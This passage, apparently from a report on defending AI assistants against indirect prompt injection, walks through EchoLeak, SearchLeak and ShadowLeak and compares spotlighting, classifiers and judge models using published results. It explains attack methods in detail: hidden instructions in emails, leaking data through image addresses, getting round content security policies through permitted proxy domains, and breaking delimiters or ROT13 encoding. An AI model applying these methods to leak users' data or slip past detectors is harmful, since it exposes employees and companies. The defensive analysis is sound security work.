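A vendor has to display a page to find out which of its text is invisible. Khodayari and colleagues loaded each page in an automated browser, waited 30 seconds for its scripts to run, and tested whether the injected text was tiny, transparent, off the page, covered, or too close in colour to the background. A vendor could run similar tests on every passage and give the model only the visible ones.

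For a company whose assistants read 10,000 emails a day, a 30-second wait for each email would take 83 hours of browser time a day. Email programs normally don't run scripts, so emails need almost no wait, but web pages do need one. Unit 42 found a page whose script decoded hidden text after a delay, so a scanner that checked too early would miss it. A website can also recognise an AI agent and send it a different page from the one people see, so the vendor has to run the comparison on the same copy that the model will read.

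Visibility is also a matter of degree. Khodayari and colleagues counted text as hidden when its contrast with the background was below 4.5 to 1, the minimum that web accessibility guidelines set for normal text. They applied this test only to text they had already confirmed as an injection, so false alarms did not matter. As a general filter, the test would delete a lot of legitimate small print in pale grey. With a lower threshold, an attacker could use text that passes the test but hardly anyone would notice.

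### What stripping costs

Web designers hide text for good reasons. A help page may hide each answer until a visitor clicks on the question, and a newsletter may contain separate versions for phones and computers. If a filter deletes all hidden text, the assistant may wrongly tell an employee that the help page has no answer.

Alternative text can be the only words in an email made up of one large picture, and an agent that operates websites may need the ARIA label to know what a button does. But if a vendor keeps this text, attackers can write in it too. Limiting the length of each description would help a little, but a request for file names would still fit.

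Converting HTML to plain text also removes layout. In a long email thread, indentation may be the only sign of who wrote which sentence, and without it a summary could attribute a supplier's demand to a colleague. Removing link destinations makes the employee less safe in one respect, because an assistant given only a link's wording cannot warn that a link labelled with the bank's name goes to a different site.

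### How an answer leaks data

A model that follows an injection can write data, such as a list of file names, into the address of an image on the attacker's server. When the browser requests the image, the server records the address and the data in it. The employee may notice only a broken picture. A link sends the data only when the employee clicks it.

Vendors have known about these leaks for years. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a February 2024 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. A phishing email made the assistant search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a link, using invisible characters. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July. Amazon closed a leak in Amazon Q for Business by no longer displaying links. By June 2025, Willison (2025), who coined the term "prompt injection", had seen such attacks in a dozen products.

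The simplest remedy is to block images from other websites. Users lose little, since few answers about email or files need them. Microsoft blocked leaks through Markdown images after the researcher Johann Rehberger reported one, and later blocked certain untrusted links as well.

Links are harder to give up, because employees use them to check an assistant's sources. A vendor can allow only links to the company's own sites, or show the full address and ask the user before opening it. Rewriting addresses is less reliable. Cutting off everything after the question mark, where addresses usually carry data, breaks many legitimate links. Microsoft points out that an attacker can also put the data elsewhere in the address, including in the server name.

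In a stricter design, the model never writes an address. The application replaces each link in the source with a number and restores the original address when it displays the answer, so the model cannot put a file name in an address. An attacker could still leak a little information by supplying many links and having the model choose among them, but that is much slower than copying out a list of files.

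A content security policy can catch what these filters miss. The application's server sends the browser this set of rules, which includes a list of domains the page may load images from. The browser will not request an image from any other domain, whatever the model has written. But the policy does not normally block a link that the employee clicks. It also fails if a listed server will fetch addresses from outside the list.

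### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, combined gaps in several of these measures. Aim Labs, the research team at Aim Security, found it in January 2025 and described it in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025).

The attacker only had to send an email to someone in the company. The email was long and had sections on many everyday topics, so Copilot was likely to retrieve part of it when the employee asked about one of them. Its instructions then made Copilot take the most sensitive information in the conversation and put it in the address of an image. The employee did not have to click on anything. Four safeguards stood in the way:

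| Safeguard | Purpose | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Stop injections before the model reads them | The email addressed its instructions to a human reader and never mentioned AI |
| Link filter | Remove outside links from answers | It missed a less common way of writing links in Markdown |
| Image filter | Remove outside images from answers | It missed the same way of writing images |
| Content security policy | Let the browser load images only from listed domains | A listed Microsoft service would fetch any outside address on request |

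To get around the policy, the researchers searched the listed domains for a service that would pass on a request. They found one in SharePoint that worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site, and one in Teams that needed no invitation. The email also told its reader never to refer to it, so Copilot did not name it as a source.

The classifier is probabilistic, so it was bound to miss some attacks. The other three safeguards were fixed rules that worked as defined, but their definitions were incomplete. A filter that searches an answer for forbidden patterns has to cover every way of writing a link. It is safer to convert the answer into page elements first and keep only the permitted ones, because every way of writing a link then produces the same element.

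Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory on 11 June, according to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025). It told customers they did not need to do anything and said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. *EchoLeak* mentions changes that remove embedded images and the overlooked type of link from incoming outside content. Microsoft reportedly also added options to restrict Copilot's use of outside communications. Reddy and Gujral worked only from public information, so it remains uncertain how Microsoft closed each gap.

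They also compare possible defences, but without running experiments. They judge that a strict content security policy would have stopped the automatic leak, and that marking the email as outside content would not have been enough by itself.

Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Buyers may care more about whether they could have protected themselves, and Ravia knew of no customer setting that could have prevented the attack. Aim Security sells protection for AI applications, so it had an interest in saying this, but the claim is consistent with Microsoft fixing the flaw entirely on its own servers.

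### A similar leak a year later

In *SearchLeak* (June 2026), the security company Varonis disclosed another leak in Copilot. The attack began with a link to Microsoft's own website that had instructions for Copilot in its address. One click made Copilot search the employee's mailbox and put the title of an email, which might contain a security code, into the address of an image.

Copilot's filter turned HTML in an answer into harmless text, but only once the answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it had already requested the image by then. The content security policy permitted images from Bing, and the servers behind Bing's image search fetched the attacker's address. Microsoft has since patched the flaw, as the OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) also records.

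Microsoft says that when a flaw is reported, it looks for variants. Yet Bing was already on the list of permitted domains that Ravia published in 2025, alongside the Teams domain that EchoLeak used. That list had about 30 entries, many of which covered every server in a domain. Checking a list that long for every service that will fetch an outside address is slow, so a shorter list is safer.

A content security policy can only block requests that come from the employee's browser. ShadowLeak, a flaw researchers reported to OpenAI in June 2025, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. An email with visually hidden instructions made the agent look for sensitive messages and visit a web address that contained what it found. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that the request might never appear in the user's browser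 or the employer's monitoring, because the agent ran on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August. For agents that browse by themselves, the vendor has to restrict outgoing requests on its own servers.

### Fixed rules and visible text

Several of these measures are deterministic, including the refusal to display outside images. If the vendor deletes every comment, meta tag and attribute, no injection in them can reach the model. A content security policy prevents images from leaking data from the browser, as long as no server it allows fetches outside addresses. Deleting text hidden by styling is less certain, because the vendor has to decide how small or faint text must be to count as hidden.

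None of the inbound measures affects instructions in visible text. EchoLeak's email, as Ravia describes it, relied on its wording rather than on hidden formatting, and the injection on the fake betting site was also visible. A supplier's email that states a false invoice amount in ordinary black text would also pass.

In the late-delivery example, stripping the HTML would leave a visible request for file names in the email. If the model follows the request, the names may appear in the summary, but they cannot leak through outside images or links when those are blocked. An assistant that can send messages could still include the names in a reply to the supplier.

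## How does spotlighting mark untrusted text, and what does it cost?

Spotlighting leaves an outsider's words in the model's input and labels them as untrusted. Vendors can use it against injections that cleaning misses, such as an openly worded request for file names in the supplier's email. Hines, Lopez and colleagues introduced the technique at Microsoft in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024). Spotlighting changes only the text the application sends, so it works even with a model the vendor rents and cannot retrain.

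### A transformation and a rule

Spotlighting transforms the untrusted text, and the system prompt explains the change and tells the model not to follow instructions in that text. The rule does little by itself. When Hines and colleagues only told GPT-3.5-Turbo not to follow instructions in a document, attacks succeeded almost as often as before.

The table shows the three forms of spotlighting, applied to the sentence "The order will ship on Friday."

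| Form | What the application does | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Delimiting | Puts a symbol before and after the text | `<<The order will ship on Friday.>>` |
| Datamarking | Replaces each space with a marker | `The^order^will^ship^on^Friday.` |
| Encoding | Rewrites the text in another code, here base64 | `VGhlIG9yZGVyIHdpbGwgc2hpcCBvbiBGcmlkYXku` |

Delimiting marks only the two ends of the text, so in a long contract an injection may be thousands of words from the nearest marker. Datamarking repeats the marker at every word. Encoding makes the whole text look different from ordinary language. Base64, for example, writes any data using 64 common characters, and capable models can usually read it without a decoding tool.

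The vendor also has to decide which text to mark. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind marked an email's sender, subject and body, because an attacker could control all three. Shared files are harder to mark because an employee's own document may contain a supplier's comment, and the application can mark that comment only if it tracks who wrote each passage.

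### The 2024 experiment

To test the three forms, Hines and colleagues generated 1,000 synthetic documents containing variations of one simple attack, which told the model to forget its instructions and reply with only a keyword. They counted an attack as successful only if the keyword replaced the answer, so a proper summary that mentioned the strange instruction counted as a failed attack. They ran the tests on the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, and on the older text-davinci-003.

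Without a defence, about 60 per cent of attacks on GPT-3.5-Turbo succeeded. Delimiters roughly halved that rate. Datamarking reduced it to 3.1 per cent when the model summarised documents and 8.0 per cent when it answered questions about them. With encoding, the rates were 0.0 and 1.8 per cent. Datamarking also worked on the other models, where the rate was 1.0 per cent for GPT-4 in question answering and 0.0 per cent for text-davinci-003 in both tasks.

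The keyword made the results easy to score, but the attack was crude and the test was static. Newer models often resist such attacks without an added defence. In *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks*, Pai (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, 90 documents containing a blunt command to ignore its instructions. With no defence in place, the model followed none of the commands. The 2024 percentages are therefore a poor guide to how much protection spotlighting would add to a product today.

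Hines and colleagues also tried adding a few examples of injections and correct responses to the system prompt. This brought the attack success rate on GPT-3.5-Turbo below 5 per cent, but they distrusted the result because the examples could reflect only known attacks and it was hard to keep them from resembling the attacks in the test.

### The cost in quality and tokens

Datamarking did not reduce GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores on four standard tests, which included answering questions about a passage and judging whether film reviews were positive. With encoding, its scores fell, and it made mistakes in decoding the text and sometimes invented content. GPT-4 did well on most of the tests with encoded text. Hines and colleagues therefore recommended encoding only for the most capable models and datamarking for the rest.

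However, the near-zero attack rates for encoding came from GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model that read encoded text badly. Some of the apparent protection may have come from that weakness, because a model that can't make out the delivery date in an encoded email may not make out an injection either.

*Defense against Prompt Injection Attacks via Mixture of Encodings* (Zhang, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) tested base64 on later versions of GPT-4 and on GPT-4o, using 50 types of attack. It also measured ordinary performance on nine tasks, some of which appear below. The task scores are out of 100, but the measure varies by task.

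| Test | GPT-4, plain text | GPT-4, base64 | GPT-4o, plain text | GPT-4o, base64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, emails | 14.3% | 3.4% | 12.0% | 1.9% |
| Attack success rate, tables | 34.5% | 10.4% | 36.8% | 1.4% |
| Academic exam questions | 83.0 | 44.6 | 79.9 | 64.9 |
| School mathematics in several languages | 38.6 | 19.1 | 53.1 | 5.2 |
| Translation from English to German | 49.2 | 39.9 | 49.6 | 14.1 |
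| Summaries of chat conversations | 41.1 | 37.9 | 41.3 | 35.9 |
| Judging film reviews | 94.2 | 95.9 | 91.7 | 72.8 |

These results partly agree with the earlier ones. GPT-4 again handled film reviews and questions about a passage without loss. The large losses came in mathematics, exam questions and translation, which the 2024 experiment didn't cover. The newer GPT-4o lost more than GPT-4 on seven of the nine tasks, all except the exam questions and a set of general-knowledge questions, so a vendor can't assume that an upgrade will make encoding safer to use.

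However, Zhang and colleagues encoded the question itself. In a workplace assistant, the employee's request would stay in plain text and only the email would be in base64, so the loss may be smaller. The loss would probably still matter when the answer depends on working through the outside text, such as checking the sums on an invoice.

To recover the lost quality, they had the model answer once from the plain text, once from base64 and once from a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter three places along the alphabet, and then combine the answers. GPT-4o's mathematics score rose back to 52.0, and no more than 1.5 per cent of attacks succeeded, but each answer cost about 3.5 times as much as one without a defence. Base64 alone cost 1.31 times as much. Both cost figures assume that an output token costs four times as much as an input token, in line with common pricing.

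Google put a marker after every eight characters, which roughly doubled the number of tokens in the marked text. This added only 100 to 200 tokens to a typical request, but marking a long contract would add far more.

These benchmarks don't measure how the rule interferes with legitimate tasks that require an assistant to follow instructions in untrusted text. For example, an employee may ask it to make the changes a client lists in an email. A strict rule would prevent this, while a looser one would rely on the model to identify which instructions the employee meant.

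### How an attacker can get around the marks

Hines and colleagues advise defenders to assume that an attacker has seen the whole system prompt. Such an attacker can easily defeat delimiting by writing the closing symbol in the middle of an email, so that whatever follows appears to be outside the untrusted text. They included delimiting only for comparison and recommend against using it.

Simple datamarking fails when the text has no spaces, because the application has nowhere to put the marker. One suggested fix is to insert markers at random points between tokens. The vendor should also delete the marker character from incoming text, so that an attacker can't supply it. One suitable character is U+E000, which Unicode reserves for private use and which ordinary text should not contain.

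Encoding can fail if the vendor chooses a simple substitution cipher such as ROT13, which moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. Applying ROT13 twice restores the original text, so if a supplier sent the line "Gur beqre jvyy fuvc ba Sevqnl.", the application would turn it into "The order will ship on Friday." An attacker could encode an injection in the same way, and the application's own encoding step would turn it back into plain English before the model read it. The Caesar cipher that Zhang and colleagues used has the same weakness.

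Hines and colleagues prefer base64, which they call a one-way transformation, though strictly it isn't, since anyone can decode it. It offers protection because its output contains no spaces or full stops, so an attacker would find it much harder to write an input that base64 turns into a readable sentence.

### Random markers

A vendor can also make the marker unpredictable by generating a new one for each request and naming it in the system prompt. If the marker consists of k characters, each chosen at random from a set of N, the chance of guessing it is:

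P(correct guess) = 1 / N^k

A five-character marker drawn from a set of 30 characters has 30^5, or 24.3 million, possible values. An attacker who tries 1,000 different guesses against the same marker has about a one in 24,300 chance of finding it. A two-character marker would have 900 possible values, so 1,000 guesses could cover them all.

The calculation assumes the marker changes with every request. If the vendor keeps one marker for a whole conversation and the model repeats it in a message to the attacker, the attacker no longer has to guess it.

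The formula gives the chance that an attacker can forge the marker, not the chance that the attack will fail. Software that checks a password refuses access whenever the password is wrong, but the rule given to a language model only makes some responses more likely than others. An attacker can therefore ignore the marker and write a request that the model is likely to follow anyway.

Role tags have the same limitation. Ye and colleagues found that the style of a text could outweigh the tag around it, even though developers train models on those tags. A model has had no comparable training on a marker invented for a single request. Shi and colleagues report that Google's adaptive attacks on Gemini 2.0 also succeeded against marked text more than half of the time.

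### The comparison with telephone signalling

Hines and colleagues explain this limit with the history of the telephone. Early networks sent callers' voices and the signals that controlled the call over the same line, and the two sometimes interfered. Engineers then moved the control signals to frequencies away from those of the voice. This stopped most accidental interference, but callers learned to imitate the control tones to make free long-distance calls, known as phone phreaking. Later systems prevented this by sending control signals over a separate channel.

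Spotlighting resembles the use of separate frequencies on a telephone line. It may help a model distinguish an outsider's text from the vendor's instructions, but both still travel on the same channel. It should therefore work better against accidents, such as the team-event email that a model answered without being asked, than against an attacker who studies the defence. Current language models have no equivalent of the separate telephone channel, though some researchers have tried to imitate one through training.

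Spotlighting's inventors acknowledge that they don't clearly understand how it works inside a model. Experiments by Shi and colleagues suggested that markers work mainly by breaking up words, which makes a model less likely to interpret them as a command. The researchers expect the method to be weak in Chinese and Japanese, where a single character can carry the meaning of a word, which the markers would leave intact.

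More capable models should benefit more from markers if the markers work as labels, because these models follow the vendor's rule more reliably. They may benefit less if the markers work by disrupting the text, because they are better at reading broken words.

### Tests on later models

Google's results fit the second explanation somewhat better. Shi and colleagues used three automated methods to find injections that made an undefended model send out a user's passport number, then retried them with markers throughout the text. The ranges below cover the best injection from each method.

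| Model | Attack success rate: no defence | Attack success rate: interleaved markers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 82 to 98% | 0 to 3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 88 to 99% | 3 to 33% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 97 to 100% | 13 to 75% |

The markers gave the most protection to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a less powerful model than Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the least to the newer Gemini 2.0 Flash. But the Gemini 2.0 tests used new injections, and a calendar instead of email, so the difference between the generations may have other causes. The 75 per cent figure came from a method that writes injections in natural language. The figure for a method that adds strings of random tokens fell to 13 per cent, as one would expect if markers disrupt exact sequences.

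The low rates on Gemini 1.5 Flash also had a drawback, because the model returned an empty answer in 44 per cent of cases under one of the three methods and 68 per cent under another. In those cases, an attacker who only wanted to keep an employee from getting a summary would have succeeded. Google suggests showing the user a standard message when the answer is empty. It saw no significant increase in empty answers for harmless emails, and the quality of summaries hardly changed.

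Datamarking did less well in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. On GPT-4o, it reduced the attack success rate from 12.0 to 9.8 per cent for emails and from 26.0 to 22.7 per cent for news articles, but from 36.8 to 13.8 per cent for tables. But they describe the method as appending boundary characters to the outside text, which sounds more like delimiting. Their figures may therefore be weak evidence of how well markers placed throughout a text work.

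Test results for "spotlighting" may apply to only one of its forms. AgentDojo, the benchmark of everyday office tasks, includes a version that uses delimiters, the form that spotlighting's inventors advise against. Yu and colleagues used that version for comparison, and so did *RAISED* (2026), which wraps every tool result in a pair of symbols. A poor result in such a test doesn't show that datamarking or encoding would fail, and a vendor that uses only delimiters can't rely on the low rates that the 2024 experiment found for those other two forms.

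Delimiters have had mixed results on newer models. *AgentShield* (2026) reports that they lowered the attack success rate on Llama 3.3, made no difference on DeepSeek-V3 and raised it by 3.3 percentage points on GPT-4o-mini. GPT-5-mini followed no injections with or without them, so the test could not show whether they helped. In *AutoDojo* (2026), spotlighting raised the success rate of fixed attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash in all three settings, from 23.6 to 24.3 per cent in banking, 86.7 to 89.5 per cent in workplace chat and 50.7 to 59.3 per cent in travel.

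Pai compared blunt commands with disguised injections, which imitate the language of the surrounding document. One disguised injection was a fake analyst comment in an investment fund report, claiming that the fund was low-risk. He tested each model on 90 cases of each kind and wrapped each document in a label marking it as untrusted.

| Model | Blunt command: no defence | Blunt command: delimiters | Disguised injection: no defence | Disguised injection: delimiters |
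|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 14.4% | 6.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 38.9% | 11.1% | 21.1% | 20.0% |

Delimiters clearly helped Gemini against blunt commands, but not against disguised ones. The improvement on Claude Haiku 4.5 was seven cases, 13 against 6, which could be chance. Pai used a language model to decide which attacks succeeded and wrote the documents for the test, so the rates may differ for real business files.

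Marking would struggle with the analyst's comment because the rule only forbids the model from obeying instructions in the document, and a false claim about risk is not an instruction. Marking can show that the claim came from outside but not that it is false, and an employee who asks for a summary wants the model to use what the document says.

Rewriting the document worked better. Pai had Claude Haiku paraphrase each document in neutral language before the main model read it, which cut the success rate of disguised injections to between 3.3 and 10.0 per cent. This form of sanitisation added one to two seconds per document. Adding delimiters did not consistently improve the results further.

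### Spotlighting in Azure

Microsoft sells spotlighting through its cloud platform, Azure, as an option within Prompt Shields, whose main component is a classifier. Microsoft first presented spotlighting and Prompt Shields side by side in March 2024, when Zarfati (2024), one of the inventors of spotlighting, described it as a prompt-engineering technique. The company announced the spotlighting option in Azure at its Build conference in 2025.

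A June 2026 copy of the documentation still lists the feature as a preview. The feature converts documents to base64, so Azure customers get the form of spotlighting with the lowest attack rates in the 2024 experiment and the greatest risk to quality. It is off by default, and customers turn it on in the settings for document attacks. It works only when an application calls the model through the Chat Completions API, one of the interfaces for sending requests to a model.

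Microsoft charges no separate fee for spotlighting, but customers pay for the extra tokens. Base64 turns every three bytes into four characters, so a document becomes a third longer in characters. Its token count can grow by more, because common English words often take only one token each. A large document may then exceed the model's input limit. The model also sometimes mentions in its answer that the document was in base64, which would puzzle an employee who asked only for a summary. Microsoft suggests telling the model not to mention the encoding or, if the remarks are too disruptive, turning spotlighting off, which also removes the protection.

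The documentation page gives no attack success rate and omits the researchers' warning that encoding can badly damage weaker models' answers. In its preview announcement, Microsoft cites the 2024 fall in attack success from over 50 per cent to below 2 per cent, but that was measured on models that are now old. A customer would have to test the feature on its own model and documents, with tasks that include calculation as well as summarising.

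Microsoft's descriptions also differ on what the feature does. *Protecting against indirect prompt injection attacks in MCP* (2025), a Microsoft guide to securing a common standard for connecting models to tools, lists spotlighting separately from delimiters and datamarking, although the original research treats those as two forms of spotlighting. The preview announcement shows a sample response that identifies a suspicious sentence and rates its risk, as a detector would. The documentation describes only the conversion to base64, which produces no alerts. A security team that wants alerts about attacks on its assistant would also need the classifier.

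## How does a judge model detect an injection, and when is it wrong?

Trained classifiers and prompted judges both miss some injections and flag some harmless text. Their error rates depend on the model, the input text and the threshold the vendor sets.

### From an email to a verdict

When the supplier's email arrives, the application first selects the text to send to the detector. It may send only the body, or add the subject line, the text of attachments and the employee's request. Small classifiers accept only short inputs, so the application has to split long documents. If a detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless passages and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one passage in about 10 per cent of harmless contracts split into ten passages.

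A classifier then checks, in effect, whether the text resembles the attacks in its training set, while a judge answers a question the vendor wrote. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) told the model to play a security-minded AI researcher, warned it that hackers wrote some of the inputs, and asked it whether the text was an injection, yes or no.

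A classifier usually gives a score, and the vendor chooses a threshold above which the text counts as an injection. Chen and colleagues set the threshold from harmless text alone. They choose β, the share of harmless texts they are willing to flag, and calculate:

threshold = the (1 − β) quantile of the scores of harmless texts

With 10,000 old emails and β at 1 per cent, the threshold is the score that only 100 of the emails exceed. The false-alarm rate will hold for new mail only if the new mail resembles the old. Chen and colleagues aimed for a rate of 5 per cent on one collection of harmless text. On another collection, their detector flagged 2.9 per cent when it ran on one model and between 4.75 and 7.8 per cent on a second model, depending on its settings.

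When the detector flags an email, the application can block it, remove the suspicious part, warn the employee or ask for approval. Microsoft leaves this choice to the application that calls Prompt Shields. Microsoft can also send the alerts to a security portal, where staff can compare them with other incidents.

Each response to a detected injection has a drawback. Blocking the text also keeps its legitimate content from the employee, and Zhong and colleagues point out that this amounts to a denial of service. Someone could stop colleagues from getting a summary of a shared report by inserting an obvious injection that the detector would catch. Removal needs a detector that locates the injection, and most detectors only label the text as a whole. A warning doesn't stop the main model from reading the injection. Asking for approval puts the decision on an employee who may not see the hidden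 text and may approve requests out of habit.

### Classifiers and judges compared

Microsoft trained Prompt Shields on known injection techniques in several languages and continually updates it. The first version of Meta's classifier, PromptGuard, has 86 million parameters, very few for a language model. Li and Liu (2024) introduced a third classifier in *InjecGuard*, later renamed it PIGuard, and published both the model and its training data.

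To train the PIGuard classifier, Li and Liu gathered 61,089 harmless texts and 15,666 injections, most of them from public datasets. Some formats, such as CSV files, were rare, so they had a language model write injections in 17 formats. These additions helped the classifier catch more attacks but also made it flag more harmless sentences containing words common in attacks, such as "ignore". To find the tokens it was biased against, they fed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token cannot be an injection, so each one it flagged revealed a bias. They generated 1,000 harmless texts from the flagged tokens, added them to the training data and retrained the classifier from scratch.

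Li and Liu also created NotInject, a test of 339 harmless sentences that each contain one to three such trigger words. The table compares PIGuard with PromptGuard, with products from the security companies ProtectAI and Lakera, and with GPT-4o prompted to act as a judge.

| Detector | Harmless trigger-word sentences passed | Other harmless text passed | Attacks caught | Time per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
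| PromptGuard | 0.9% | 26.8% | 97.1% | 15 ms |
| ProtectAI v2 | 56.6% | 86.2% | 48.6% | 16 ms |
| Lakera Guard | 87.6% | 90.9% | 53.2% | 710 ms |
| PIGuard | 87.3% | 85.7% | 77.4% | 15 ms |
| GPT-4o as judge | 86.7% | 90.8% | 79.1% | 7,907 ms |

PromptGuard caught the most attacks because it flagged nearly everything. PIGuard performed nearly as well as GPT-4o in about a five-hundredth of the time. Processing one million messages in sequence would take PIGuard about four hours and GPT-4o about 91 days. A vendor can process many messages at once, but it still pays for the computing, and an employee would notice GPT-4o's eight-second delay on each message. These results are from 2024, and both the judges and the classifiers have changed since.

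A judge's main advantage should be that it can read the employee's request and the company's rules along with the email. It could then recognise that a request for file names does not belong in a summary task. The comparison above did not test this, since GPT-4o received only the text and a question about it.

A judge is also quicker to update, because the vendor can add a description of a new attack to the judge's prompt. A classifier must be retrained on new examples, which can introduce new errors, as PIGuard's extra formats did. Changing a judge's prompt or replacing its model can also change which errors it makes, so both need testing after an update.

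### One judge or three

Wu and Maslowski (2025), in *CourtGuard*, tested whether a debate makes a judge more accurate. One model argues that the text is an injection, another argues that it is harmless, and a third reads both arguments and decides. They compared this debate with a single judge, using three models small enough to run on a local computer. The attacks were 5,000 emails from a public prompt-injection contest, and the harmless texts were 330 of the NotInject sentences.

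| Model | Attacks caught: single judge | Attacks caught: CourtGuard | Harmless sentences passed: single judge | Harmless sentences passed: CourtGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 95.7% | 73.8% | 58.5% | 73.6% |
| Llama 3.3 8B | 59.8% | 14.9% | 90.6% | 94.5% |
| Phi-4 mini | 17.4% | 25.6% | 99.1% | 99.1% |

With Gemma and Llama, CourtGuard raised fewer false alarms than a single judge but missed many more attacks. With Phi, it caught somewhat more attacks without raising more false alarms, but still missed three quarters of them. The choice of model made a larger difference than the debate, since the single judge caught between 17 and 96 per cent of the attacks depending on the model.

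Wu and Maslowski suggest that CourtGuard raises fewer false alarms because its judge has to consider the harmless explanation, while a single judge often commits to a verdict at the start of its answer. They may be right, but a vendor could also reduce false alarms by telling a single judge to flag only clear cases, and the experiment does not show that the debate works better than that instruction. They conclude that CourtGuard is generally worse at detecting injections than a single judge. They adjusted the prompts on Gemma with only 19 examples and tested only static attacks. CourtGuard also needs three model calls for each email.

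### Known-answer detection

*DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) describes another method, which gives a model a trivial task and checks whether the untrusted text stops the model from doing it. The application generates a random key, tells a detection model to repeat the key and ignore the text that follows, and then appends the supplier's email. If the answer contains the key, the email passes. If the key is missing, the model has probably followed an instruction in the email, so the application flags it. An attacker cannot supply the right answer in advance because the key is secret and random.

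The method therefore depends on the detection model being easy to mislead. In tests by Zhong and colleagues on 5,000 injected and 5,000 harmless texts, the results varied enormously with the model:

| Detection model | Harmless texts flagged | Injections missed |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 81.8% | 3.8% |
| Dolly 7B | 81.1% | 8.4% |
| LLaMA2 7B | 9.5% | 43.8% |
| ChatGLM 6B | 7.9% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA3 8B | 0.0% | 99.5% |

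LLaMA3 almost always repeated the key, so it detected almost no injections. Yet when it performed ordinary tasks on a sample of the same injected texts, 60.8 per cent of the attacks succeeded. A model can therefore repeat the key and still follow the injection in its real work. Falcon, by contrast, often failed to repeat the key even when the text was harmless, perhaps because it is a weak model that loses track of its task.

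Liu and colleagues responded by making the detection model easier to mislead. They search for injections that control the main model but still let the detection model repeat the key, then retrain the detection model to fail on those injections while still repeating the key for clean text. Training alternates between these two steps. In their tests, the resulting detector, DataSentinel, missed at most 7 per cent of existing attacks and flagged almost no harmless texts. Standard known-answer detection missed up to 21 per cent of one class of attacks and flagged up to 10 per cent of harmless texts for some tasks.

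DataSentinel works less well when the attacker's task is the same as the user's. If an employee asks whether a message is spam, the attacker may only need to choose words that change the answer. The message then contains no competing instruction to stop the detection model from repeating the key. A false amount in an invoice would probably go undetected for the same reason.

### Judging the text or the action

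An input judge assesses untrusted content before the main model acts on it. An action judge runs when the main model proposes an action, such as searching a folder or sending a message, and checks whether the action serves the user's request. If the supplier's email contains an open request for a list of files, an input judge may treat the request as ordinary. An action judge would compare the employee's request for a summary with the assistant's proposed search of the company's files, and that mismatch is much easier to recognise.

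Judging actions also requires fewer decisions than judging every message. If an assistant reads a million messages and proposes 10,000 actions, a false positive rate of 1 per cent produces about 100 false alarms when judging actions and about 10,000 when judging messages. But an action judge can't catch an injection that only distorts a summary, because there is no action to judge. It may also approve a payment to an attacker if the payee's name and the amount look plausible.

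Zhong and colleagues compared two ways of using a judge model. When DeepSeek judged the incoming text, it missed 35.9 per cent of injections and flagged 1.8 per cent of harmless texts. When it instead helped check whether the main model's answer matched the expected one, it missed between 12.6 and 23.8 per cent, depending on the main model, and flagged between 0.4 and 4.3 per cent. GPT-3.5 gained little from the same change. Some of the remaining misses may have been harmless, since a failed attack can leave a normal answer. The experiments tested written answers, so they are only indirect evidence about tool calls.

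*Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis* (Kang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) describes IntentGuard, a system that intervenes between these two points. IntentGuard makes the main model list the instructions it intends to follow as part of its reasoning. Software then compares each listed instruction with passages of the input to find where it came from. If an instruction came from untrusted content, the system either asks the user to confirm it or masks the passage and runs the model again.

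IntentGuard avoids some false alarms because it flags instructions only if the model lists them among the things it plans to do. An input detector could flag a professor's emailed directions for handing in homework, even if the model only summarises them. Kang and colleagues report no false positives on two sets of agent tasks, and say the agents completed nearly as many tasks as without IntentGuard. The check adds little overhead because the model writes the list and its answer in a single run.

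IntentGuard works only if the model reports its intentions accurately and the vendor can control the model's reasoning, which may not be possible with a rented closed model. Some tasks also require the model to follow instructions in untrusted text, such as completing the to-do items in an email. Kang and colleagues propose that the user mark that content as trusted, but this would also let through any injection in it.

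### Why the judge is also exposed

A prompted judge has to read the hostile text, so an attacker can write instructions for the judge as well as for the main model. Giving the judge no tools and limiting its answer to one word prevents it from leaking data, but an attacker can still get past it by making it answer "safe". A classifier is harder to command because it only produces a score, but the wording of an attack can still lower that score. An action judge is also exposed if the proposed message or search contains text from the attacker.

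A vendor may build the judge on the same model as the assistant, perhaps to avoid running a second one, but the judge may then share the assistant's errors. If the model treats an injected sentence as a legitimate request when writing a summary, it may make the same mistake when acting as judge. Kang and colleagues see an advantage in using one model, because it is best placed to report what it is about to do. Both arguments can be right, because a model may report its plan accurately and still misjudge whether the plan is safe. A judge from another developer would share fewer of the assistant's errors, but models trained on similar data could still make similar mistakes.

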